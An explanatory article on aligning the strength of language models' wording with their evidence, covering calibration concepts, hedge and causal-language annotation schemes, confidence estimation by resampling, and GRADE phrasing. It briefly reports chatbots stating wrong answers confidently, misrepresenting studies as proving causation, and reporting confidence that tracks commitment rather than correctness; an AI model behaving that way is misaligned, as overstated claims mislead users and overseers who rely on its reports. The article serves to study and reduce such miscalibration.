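# Matching the strength of an AI's verbal claims to the strength of its evidence

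## What it means for a claim to match its evidence

A claim matches its evidence when its wording commits the writer to as much as the evidence supports, and no more. The problem is old in scientific writing, where authors soften statements with "may" or strengthen them with "clearly". It now also concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, summarise studies and write up experiments for readers who may never look at the evidence. *Claim strength* is how much a sentence commits its writer to, and *evidence strength* is how far the evidence supports that sentence. A model overclaims when its wording is stronger than the evidence justifies and underclaims when its wording is weaker.

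Suppose that researchers survey several thousand adults and find that people who drink more coffee report less depression. A model could put the finding in any of these ways:

- Coffee drinking is associated with less depression.
- The survey suggests that coffee drinking reduces depression.
- Coffee drinking causes a fall in depression.

A writer who says "is associated with" is claiming that there is a pattern in the data. The sentence would be true even if coffee had no effect. Depression might put people off coffee, or people with steady jobs might both drink more of it and feel better. Strictly, the survey supports the pattern only among the people who took part and only for what they reported about themselves, but the sentence mentions neither limit.

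The hedge "suggests" makes the claim less certain, but "reduces" still makes it a causal claim. The writer is therefore claiming that the survey gives some reason to think coffee has an effect. Whether the survey does give such a reason depends on details the sentence leaves out, such as whether the researchers allowed for income, sleep and illness.

A writer who says "causes" is predicting what would happen if the same people changed their habits, and a reader could act on that prediction. A survey that questions people once cannot support it, because the survey does not show whether the coffee or the mood came first and cannot rule out a third factor behind both. An experiment that randomly assigned people to drink coffee or abstain could support it.

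A claim can also be too cautious. "There may possibly be some link between coffee and mood in this sample" understates a pattern that the researchers plainly observed, and "is associated with" would be too weak if several large randomised trials had all found an effect. The strength of a claim also depends on its scope and any advice it gives, as well as its certainty and causal content.

### What the model recalls and what it has in front of it

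A model often has no survey to consult. When asked whether coffee prevents depression, it may answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training that store what it retains of the training text. The evidence is then the model's own knowledge, and the strength of that evidence is the model's *intrinsic confidence*. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. "Confidence" here is a statistic about the model's output and implies nothing about whether the model feels confident.

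When the model summarises a paper or reports an experiment it has just run, the evidence for its claims is outside the model, in the study's design, sample and results. Anyone can open the document and check the claims against it.

A model's claim can match one kind of evidence but not the other. Suppose a model that has absorbed years of headlines about the benefits of coffee reads the survey and writes that it proves coffee prevents depression. If asked twenty times whether coffee prevents depression, the model would answer yes every time, so its wording matches its confidence, but it has still misreported the survey. Conversely, suppose a web page misdates the first Moon landing to 1970, and a model reading the page states as fact that the landing took place in 1970. The claim matches the page, but without the page the same model would answer 1969 every time. Attribution solves this case.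 The sentence "the page gives 1970, but the landing took place in 1969" is accurate about both the page and what the model knows.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) similarly separate output that is false about the world from output that contradicts a source text, and they focus mostly on false answers from memory. A model that can search the web also has to weigh what it retrieves against what it recalls. Yona and colleagues want tests of such systems to penalise a model for relying on a source that conflicts with its own knowledge, even when the final answer happens to be right.

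### Three notions of match

*Factual calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the standard definition: of the answers to which a model attaches a confidence of 0.45, 45 in 100 should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

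They also recount a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots fell far short of this standard. The journalists gave each chatbot a snippet of a news article and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Factual calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it is of limited use for judging any one of them. A model that attached "I am 60% sure" to every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader couldn't tell from its stated confidence which answers to doubt. The model would lack what Yona and colleagues call discrimination, which means expressing more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones.

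*Faithful calibration* compares a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence rather than with the truth. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the idea in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They define *decisiveness* as the probability a reader would give a statement from the model's wording alone, and they compute intrinsic confidence as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the statement. The wording is faithful when the two are equal.

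One of their example questions is when an airline first served a meal during a flight. Suppose a model answers "1908", and half of its answers over twenty further attempts contradict that date. Its intrinsic confidence is then 0.5. A reader would take a flat "in 1908" as close to certain, so that wording overstates the model's confidence by nearly 0.5. "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908" matches it much more closely. If all twenty attempts had agreed, the hedge would have been unnecessary. Unlike factual calibration, this assessment applies to a single answer and doesn't require knowing the true date.

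*Fit to a source* is agreement between a sentence and the document or result it reports. It doesn't depend on whether the source is correct or how confident the model is, so an accurate summary of a mistaken study still fits its source. The standard can't be reduced to a probability either. A model might rightly be 99% sure that the survey found a correlation, but only the survey's design could justify the word "causes".

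The notions differ most clearly when a model is consistently and confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that absorbed some falsehoods from conspiracy channels and flatly gives the same false answer every time anyone asks. Its faithful calibration is perfect, because the wording and the intrinsic confidence are both at the top of the scale, but its factual calibration is very poor. Fit to a source applies only when there is a source. If the model were given a study with a contrary finding, a sentence that correctly attributed the finding to the study would pass, even if the model repeated the falsehood once the study was removed.

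To fix its factual calibration, the model would have to write something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure". Yona and colleagues object that this misrepresents the model's internal state, since the model shows no sign of being unsure. They also make a practical argument that factual calibration requires a model to sort its true statements from its false ones, which models do worst in the cases where a warning would be most useful. A model that cannot sort them at all can only hedge everything equally. Faithful calibration requires only the model's own state, which is in principle always available to it.

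A model that refuses to answer when it is unsure, instead of hedging, can withhold many correct answers. In a simulation that Yona, Geva and Matias built to resemble published results, a model got 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting that rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. A hedged answer still gives the reader the information, with a warning that it may be wrong.

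A chatbot's consistency still doesn't help someone who stops taking medication because it confidently recommended coffee. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this, calling such confident errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge will remove. Researchers also disagree about whether asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals all the evidence it has. Some expect to find an internal representation of truth that better tools could read. If they are right, a model might contain signs that its consistent answer is false, and stating that answer flatly would be less honest than it looks. Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that any such representation covers the long tail of obscure facts. Their doubt seems reasonable for now, but it makes faithful calibration a minimum standard. That standard is worth having because it looks achievable, but someone deciding whether to take a drug still needs factual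 calibration.

### How training shapes the wording

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the model in a stage called post-training. Most attempts to change how a model hedges happen at this stage.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers pair questions with the answers they want and adjust the parameters to make such answers more likely. If they want hedges, they can write hedged answers. But the examples stay fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the particular model has learned by that point in its training. Yona and colleagues call this problem the bootstrapping paradox. If an example gives "I don't know" as the answer for a fact the model has already learned, it trains the model to express uncertainty it does not have.

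In *reinforcement learning*, the developers supply a scoring rule instead of finished answers. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt is scored by the rule, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The choice of rule therefore strongly affects what the model learns. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one scores no worse than "I don't know", any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

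The best-known form of *training on human preferences* is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. If the raters like assured answers, the model learns to sound assured, even if it learns nothing else. Users' preference for decisive answers may partly explain why models trained this way rarely hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias cite growing evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that post-training degrades them, leaving models markedly more overconfident. If so, matching claims to evidence depends partly on preserving those signals during post-training.

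Attempts to train the wording directly go back to two papers from 2022. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues, in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, trained a separate predictor to estimate how likely a chatbot's answer was to be correct, then used the estimate as a control signal to steer the chatbot towards more or less certain phrasing. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned an early GPT model on arithmetic problems to state its confidence along with its answer, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "medium confidence". Ulmer and colleagues, who counted 53 relevant publications from 2022 onwards, credit these two papers with spurring the field and laying the groundwork for its main methods, asking a model for its confidence and fine-tuning it on confidence targets. Yona and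 colleagues point out that the models in the Mielke study were small and answered only about 5% of questions correctly on one standard trivia test, and that the study scored answers only as hedged or not, so "I'm almost sure" counted the same as "I have no idea". Both papers dealt with factual calibration and not with whether a sentence fits a document.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "calibrated" among the components of honesty it wants from Claude. First, Claude's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Second, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is almost word for word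 the definition of faithful calibration. The confidently wrong model in the thought experiment would meet this second requirement but fail the first.

Other parts of the honesty section bear on whether a claim matches its source, though the section never mentions causal wording or ranks verbs by strength. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. A summary that used "is associated with" and then advised readers to drink more coffee would create such an impression, because readers would infer a causal link even though each word is defensible. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". These norms apply only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay requested by a user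 may argue more strongly than the evidence warrants.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is closest to faithful calibration, since it concerns the model's account of its own state. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and contrasted OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

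Both companies present these standards as aims. On its web page for *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. OpenAI writes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The German trade site KIberblick includes this caveat near the top of *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) and adds that only use can show how well the models comply.

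## Grading how strong a claim is

Developers who want a model's wording to match its evidence need a way to grade the wording. One scale from weak to strong isn't enough, because a sentence can be cautious in one respect and bold in another. Each of the four dimensions of claim strength needs its own grade:

- Certainty is how likely the writer makes a statement out to be. "Probably" is weaker than "definitely".
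- Causal content is what separates "causes" from "is associated with" in the coffee example.
- Scope is whom and what the statement covers. "The nurses in the study slept better" covers a sample. "Nurses sleep better" covers a whole category, and the present tense turns a past result into a general rule, a change that also turns up in AI summaries.
- Advice is whether the writer recommends an action, and how firmly. "Clinics could consider it" is weaker than "clinics should offer it".

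A hedge usually weakens a claim on only one dimension. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A scientific paper reported a correlation between fathers talking to their adolescent children about weight and dieting or unhealthy ways of controlling weight. In the version written for the public, parents who talk to kids about their weight could be causing eating disorders. "Could" makes this version less certain, so someone who looked only at the hedge would call it more careful. But it claims causation, where the original reported a correlation, and it covers mothers as well as fathers and children of any age.

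*Watch your language* (Sargeant, O'Connor and colleagues, 2022) assessed certainty separately from causal content in a review of 200 veterinary studies. It recorded whether each study used causal wording, and then whether qualifiers such as "might" or "appears to" accompanied that wording always, sometimes or never. "Might reduce" therefore still counted as causal wording.

### What hedges are for

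*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) credits the linguist George Lakoff with introducing the term "hedging" in 1972. Lakoff was interested in categories with unclear boundaries. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" means that it is a poor example of a bird, not that they are unsure what a penguin is.

Ken Hyland, an applied linguist, later studied hedges in scientific articles alongside boosters such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". In work published between 1996 and 2005, he argued that scientists often hedge for reasons other than doubt. A hedge can make a statement more precise, since "about half the patients largely recovered" may describe an untidy result better than an unhedged statement would. Scientists can also hedge to anticipate objections. Someone who writes "we suggest" leaves colleagues room to disagree and has less to retract if later work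 contradicts the claim.

If Hyland is right, hedges alone don't show how much a writer doubts a claim. A model that writes "the drug typically lowers blood pressure by roughly five points" uses two hedges to state a firm finding accurately. A model can also copy the polite phrasing of scientific papers and put "we suggest" before an answer it gives every time.

### Marking a hedge and its reach

The first large attempts to grade hedging by computer came from biomedical text mining, where researchers wanted software to extract facts, but not guesses, from papers. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) labelled more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Two linguists worked independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

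In each speculative sentence, the linguists first marked the *cue*, the smallest unit that carries the hedge. In "most likely" the cue is "likely" alone. In "raises the question of" it is the whole phrase, because neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt by itself. They then marked the hedge's reach, the longest stretch of the sentence that the cue could affect. (Linguists call this the hedge's scope, which is unrelated to the scope of a finding.) One radiology report reads "These findings that may be from an acute pneumonia include minimal bronchiectasis as well." The reach of "may" ends at "pneumonia", so the pneumonia is a guess, but the bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways, is an observation.

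Cues are hard to spot from a list of words because the same word can be a hedge in one sentence and not in another. "Or" signalled speculation in 98% of its uses in the clinical reports, where doctors were choosing between diagnoses, but in only 9% of its uses in scientific abstracts. "Appear" is a hedge in "appears to work" but not in a sentence about larvae that appear two days late. Even the linguists often disagreed. Vincze and colleagues measured agreement with the F-score, which combines *precision* (the share of marked items that are right) with *recall* (the share of right items that were marked) and runs here from 0 to 100. The two linguists scored between 78 and 84 on cues, depending on the type of text. On the exact reach of each cue, they scored 82 for clinical reports and only 62.5 for full papers.

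The CoNLL-2010 task turned this material into a competition that drew 23 teams. Their programs had to classify sentences as factual or uncertain, and a single cue was enough to make a sentence uncertain. The best F-score was 86.4 on biology papers. A harder task required the exact cue and the exact span of text it applied to, and the best score on that task was 57.3. Those programs are long out of date, but their scores still illustrate that a yes-or-no label for the whole sentence is easier to get right, though it doesn't show which part of the sentence the writer was hedging.

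The organisers also tested the programs on Wikipedia, where the best score for classifying sentences fell to 60.2. There the programs had to find "weasel" wording, phrases such as "some people claim" that sound informative but have no source. The organisers' examples include "clearly" and "obviously", which Hyland would class as boosters, the opposite of hedges. The "uncertain" label therefore covered unsupported confidence as well as doubt, and a model trained on it would confuse the two.

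### Grading causal wording

Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, built a scheme that distinguishes "may reduce" from "may be associated with", which hedge corpora do not. They simplified Petroc Sumner and colleagues' seven-level scale to four categories and applied it to the concluding sentences of health research abstracts.

| Category | Typical wording | Labelled sentences |
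|---|---|---|
| No relationship | none of the wording below, or causal words used for something else | 1,356 |
| Correlational | "associated with", "predictor", "at high risk of" | 998 |
| Conditional causal | "increase", "lead to" or "result in", softened by "may", "might", "appear to" or "probably" | 213 |
| Direct causal | "increase", "reduce", "lead to", "effective in" | 494 |

Two annotators labelled the conclusions of 30 abstracts as a trial. Their agreement was 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One of them then labelled the rest. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT, a language model with extra pretraining on biomedical papers, to predict the labels. They trained it on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split until every sentence had been tested. BioBERT chose the right category for 90% of sentences. Its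 macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F-scores for the four categories, was 0.88 out of 1. This was accurate enough for the team to estimate how common causal wording is across some 38,000 observational studies.

BioBERT did worst on hedged causal claims, with an F-score of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for correlational claims. Hedged causal claims were also the rarest category, so it had few examples to learn from. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) cites two comparisons in which the specialised classifier beat ChatGPT models. In one, Yuheun Kim and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT also had trouble recognising causal claims softened by a hedge. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones, but anyone using a model to grade causal wording should first test it on hedged causal claims.

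Wang and Yu merged the conditional causal category into the correlational one, reasoning that general readers also often can't tell "may reduce" from "is linked with". The merged scheme makes sense for studying the impression a sentence leaves on readers. It would work poorly for checking a summary against its source, because a model could add a causal claim by changing "is linked with" to "may reduce", and the grade would stay the same.

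Researchers disagree about how strong a claim the verb "can" makes. Wang and Yu treat "can reduce" as fully causal, while Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, class statements with "can" as conditional. Both readings are defensible, because "Coffee can reduce depression" asserts that the effect exists but leaves open how often it occurs.

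Wright and Augenstein use the ordered categories to grade the main conclusion of an abstract and the matching sentence of its press release. A press release with a higher level than the abstract exaggerates the finding, and one with a lower level undersells it. The same comparison would work for a model's summary and the paper it summarises. The comparison is flawed, though, because the scale mixes how causal a claim is with how certain it is. A change from "is clearly associated with" to "may possibly cause" counts as a step up, although the claim has become more causal but less certain.

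Wührl and colleagues avoided this by grading causality, certainty and generality separately, along with sensationalism, the use of urgent or emotional language. They collected 1,600 findings, half from scientific papers and half from the news stories and tweets that reported them. To grade generality, annotators compared both versions of a finding and chose the more general one, rather than rating each on a fixed scale.

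Wührl's annotators all had degrees in relevant fields, yet they agreed only modestly, with a kappa of about 0.2 for each of the three dimensions. Agreement was lower still in pilot studies where people graded everything at once. The best classifiers reached macro-F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.58. Yu and colleagues' two annotators agreed far more closely (0.98), probably largely because they worked together from a list of typical cues and graded tidy conclusions from medical abstracts. Wührl's were crowdworkers who graded tweets and news as well as papers, in four disciplines. Chatbot answers vary at least as much as tweets and news stories, so the lower figures are the safer guide to how well such grading would work on them.

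### Scoring certainty

A category such as "conditional causal" records that a hedge is present but not how much doubt the whole sentence conveys. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had annotators rate how certain 2,200 findings from news stories and abstracts sounded, using a six-point scale. The annotators had several rounds of training, and at least two of them rated each finding in the main round. Each finding's score was the average of its ratings. Agreement between annotators was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

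In a separate round, annotators marked which aspects of a finding the wording made certain or uncertain:

- Number, as in "approximately 250 individuals".
- Extent, as in "mainly" or "a moderate increase".
- Probability, as in "possibly associated".
- Condition, as in a cure that depends on making a medicine shelf-stable.
- Framing, where "we suspect" is weaker than "we conclude".
- Suggestion, as in "patients probably need more medicine".

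Suggestion corresponds to the advice dimension. A finding can be certain in one aspect and uncertain in another. For example, scientists may firmly recommend more research because they do not know whether A affects B.

The two rounds support Hyland's view of hedges. Findings that expressed doubt about probability or suggestion had much lower overall certainty scores. Those that expressed doubt about number or extent had only slightly lower scores, as one would expect if words like "approximately" and "mainly" are used more for precision than for caution. The number of hedge words correlated only moderately with the overall score (0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some strong expressions of doubt contain no listed hedge, such as Pei and Jurgens's example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship."

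They then fine-tuned SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict the scores. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of ordinary findings. A simple statistical model based only on how often each hedge word appeared did no better than chance. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, which is useful for comparing thousands of news stories with thousands of abstracts but too noisy to judge whether a single chatbot sentence is too strong.

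### Decisiveness

Certainty can also be measured by decisiveness, the probability a reader would give that a statement is true, judging from its wording alone. Yona and colleagues score it separately for each assertion in a response. Outside knowledge doesn't count, so "Paris is definitely the capital of Peru" is highly decisive, although false. The definition doesn't rely on a list of hedge words, so any wording that affects a reader's confidence counts, including boosters and phrases that no list would contain.

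Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a judge model instead. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes a typical procedure using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prompt tells the judge to split a response into separate assertions. For example, "It was Linus Pauling, I think in 1954" becomes one assertion about the person and another about the year. A second prompt, which includes worked examples, asks the judge to score each assertion's decisiveness between 0 and 1.

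Another method is to isolate the hedge before scoring it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to copy out the hedging phrase without any of the sentence's facts, so "August 2011 sounds familiar" becomes "sounds familiar". Removing the facts should also help keep the judge's own knowledge from affecting the score. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models, and to a much lesser extent people, assign a higher probability to the same expression when they believe the accompanying statement.

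Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested how closely judge models match human readers in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, objecting that earlier researchers had checked their judge against only 18 phrases. They had four chatbots write hedged answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of them, and paid five people to rate each one from 0 to 100. On the 1,622 expressions that kept enough valid ratings, GPT-5 with the earlier decisiveness prompt was typically about 17 points away from the human average. A plainer prompt reduced the gap to about 14 points. A small language model fine-tuned on human ratings was about 7 points away, and it did the same work in just over a second, compared with more than ten minutes for GPT-5.

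The test favoured the small model because it was trained on the same kind of chatbot-written sentences. Tao and colleagues also discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its confidence level, leaving about a quarter of the original 50,000. This removed careless answers, but probably also much real disagreement between readers. Still, an error of 14 to 17 points matters because it is wider than the gap between "likely" and "better than even" in surveys of what people take such words to mean.

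### How much readers disagree

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists results from a 2015 survey that asked people to assign percentages to probability phrases. Each range below is the median plus or minus the reported spread, cut off at 0 and 100.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 84–100% |
| we believe | 75% | 60–90% |
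| likely | 70% | 59–81% |
| probably | 70% | 57–83% |
| better than even | 60% | 51–69% |
| about even | 50% | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 20% | 5–35% |
| highly unlikely | 5% | 0–22% |

Two people who read that a treatment is "likely" to work could easily differ by 20 percentage points on how likely they think that is. Phrases for small chances also produce lopsided answers. "Highly unlikely" has a median of 5% but a spread of 17 points, so some readers must have given much higher figures.

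The word "possible" divides people even more sharply. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 language models with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of human readers. The human answers for "possible" fall into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. Some readers apparently take the word to mean "not ruled out" and others "as likely as not". The human average of about 37% represents neither group. The models averaged about 51%, so a judge model could rate "possible" as much more decisive than many human readers would. For most other words, the models gave the same order as people and much closer numbers, though these tended to be somewhat higher.

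A single decisiveness score can hide misunderstandings of a word like this. Suppose four readers out of ten take "possible" to mean 5% and the other six take it to mean 50%. The average is 32%. If the model's intrinsic confidence is also 32%, the wording looks perfectly faithful, yet every reader has misunderstood it, four by 27 points and six by 18. Keeping the whole distribution of answers would expose the problem. Developers could also use the distribution to choose phrases like "about even", which means nearly the same thing to almost everyone.

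*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* reports the spread of human answers for each of 14 uncertainty expressions. In the study, 94 people read statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and judged how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The statements concerned facts that nobody could check, so that the answers would reflect the wording and not the reader's knowledge. Collecting distributions takes more readers than collecting averages, and the average may be good enough for a word whose answers cluster around one value.

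### One sentence, regraded

A model might summarise a survey of nurses with the sentence "Coffee drinking predicted lower depression scores among surveyed nurses, and clinics might recommend it." Nothing softens "predicted", so a reader would take the finding as close to certain. The finding is correlational in the scheme of Yu and colleagues, and its scope is the nurses who took part. The only hedge, "might", applies to the recommendation, but the CoNLL-2010 rule would label the entire sentence uncertain.

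The table changes one word at a time and keeps each earlier change.

| Change | Certainty of the finding | Causal content | Scope | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | high | association only | nurses in the survey | tentative |
| "predicted" becomes "produced" | high | causal | nurses in the survey | tentative |
| "possibly" goes before "produced" | low | causal | nurses in the survey | tentative |
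| "surveyed" comes out | low | causal | nurses in general | tentative |
| "produced" becomes "produces" | low | causal | nurses in general, as a standing rule | tentative |
| "might" becomes "should" | low | causal | nurses in general, as a standing rule | firm |

Adding "possibly" to a direct causal sentence lowers only its certainty. On the four-level scale, though, it moves the sentence down to conditional causal, which could look like a retreat from the causal claim.

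The sentence now reads "Coffee drinking possibly produces lower depression scores among nurses, and clinics should recommend it." It expresses less certainty than the original but is stronger in causal content, scope and advice. Farkas and colleagues include "should" in their list of typical hedge cues because it can express doubt in other sentences. A program that counted words from that list would find one hedge in the original and two in the final version, so it would grade the final version as more cautious.

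## Grading how strong the evidence is

A decisiveness score of 0.9 may be right for one sentence and far too high for another, depending on the evidence behind each. Developers therefore need to grade the evidence as well as the wording. When a model answers from memory, the grade is a probability that a program can estimate by questioning the model. When it reports a study, the grade is a judgement about the study's methods. Medicine and climate science both have rules for turning such judgements into standard phrases.

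### Asking the same question again

Yona and colleagues estimate intrinsic confidence by resampling, which means asking the same question again from scratch. For a first answer A and *k* further attempts, the formula is:

confidence in A = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *k*).

They set *k* at 20. If 8 of the 20 new answers contradict the first, the model's confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. People typically take "better than even" to mean 60%, so that phrase would be close to a perfect match.

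A judge model labels which answers contradict each other. Answers that differ only in detail, such as "1961" and "4 August 1961", don't count as contradictions. On 100 random examples, scores based on the judge's labels correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels, so the judge adds little error, at least for short factual answers.

Chance adds further error. If a model would agree with its first answer 60% of the time in the long run, the rate measured from 20 samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20), or about 0.11, so a second batch could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. Halving that error takes four times as many samples. The result also depends on how much randomness the developers allow when the model picks each word. Without any randomness, the model would give practically the same answer every time, so it would look certain of everything.

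### Other ways to estimate a model's confidence

Reading the model's *token probabilities* takes less compute than resampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. However, this figure depends on phrasing as well as content. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", two different strings with the same meaning. If a model gave each string a probability of 0.45, it would be 90% sure of the amount, but the probability of either string alone would suggest it was less than half sure.

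*Clustering by meaning* deals with this problem. Researchers sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. Suppose again that 12 of 20 answers agree. The other 8 might all name one other date or eight different dates. The resampling formula gives 0.6 either way, but entropy, a standard measure of spread, is about 1.0 bit in the first case and 2.2 bits in the second. "It was either 1908 or 1919" would suit only the first case.

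Clustering and resampling both fail when the model makes a *stable error*, giving the same wrong answer every time. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. Yet the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word, was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This gives some support to researchers who expect better tools to detect uncertainty that repeated questioning misses. But it is only one example, from a model with half a billion parameters, and doesn't show how often such uncertainty exists. Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's internals and, usually, a separate program trained on labelled answers.

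The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what the reply measures. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, so that a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The models gave their ratings before being told about this second step.

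Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well ratings separated two groups of answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one group has a higher rating than one from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings' AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for separating committed answers from abstentions than for separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two.

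Ratings could predict whether a model answers better than they predict whether it is right, even if they were honest estimates of correctness. This would happen if the model abstained whenever its estimate fell below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran took the models that answer without step-by-step reasoning and removed from their ratings everything that token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, only noise should have remained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance (0.49). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is right. That is plausible for these models, because the probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the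 ratings did.

Token probabilities are less useful for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models' uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, and little of it may remain when they write the final answer. In four of seven comparisons with such models, the ratings separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did.

A developer who trained a model to match its hedges to its reported confidence would therefore be training it partly to express how ready it is to stand by an answer. Kumaran did not test resampling, which may have weaknesses besides stable errors. But resampling doesn't rely on the model's report of its own confidence, so it is a better default when developers have the compute to generate the extra answers.

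### GRADE and the wording of medical evidence

None of these methods can grade a study that a model is summarising. For that, the most developed system is GRADE, which reviewers use to rate medical evidence. It rates everything known about one outcome, such as the effect of a drug on deaths, rather than a single paper. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning it, traditionally start at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, illustrated here with trials of coffee and depression:

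- Risk of bias: many of the people told to give up coffee dropped out, and the researchers never learned how they fared.
- Inconsistency: some trials found a clear benefit and others found harm.
- Indirectness: the trials recruited students, but the claim is about retired people.
- Imprecision: the trials were so small that the result is compatible with both a large benefit and none.
- Publication bias: researchers who found no effect probably left their trials unpublished.

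Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned the ratings into standard sentences. A reviewer picks the level of certainty and the size of the effect, and the two together determine the wording. This is a shortened version of their table, for a treatment X that reduces something:

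| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
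| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". High-certainty evidence gets no hedge at all.

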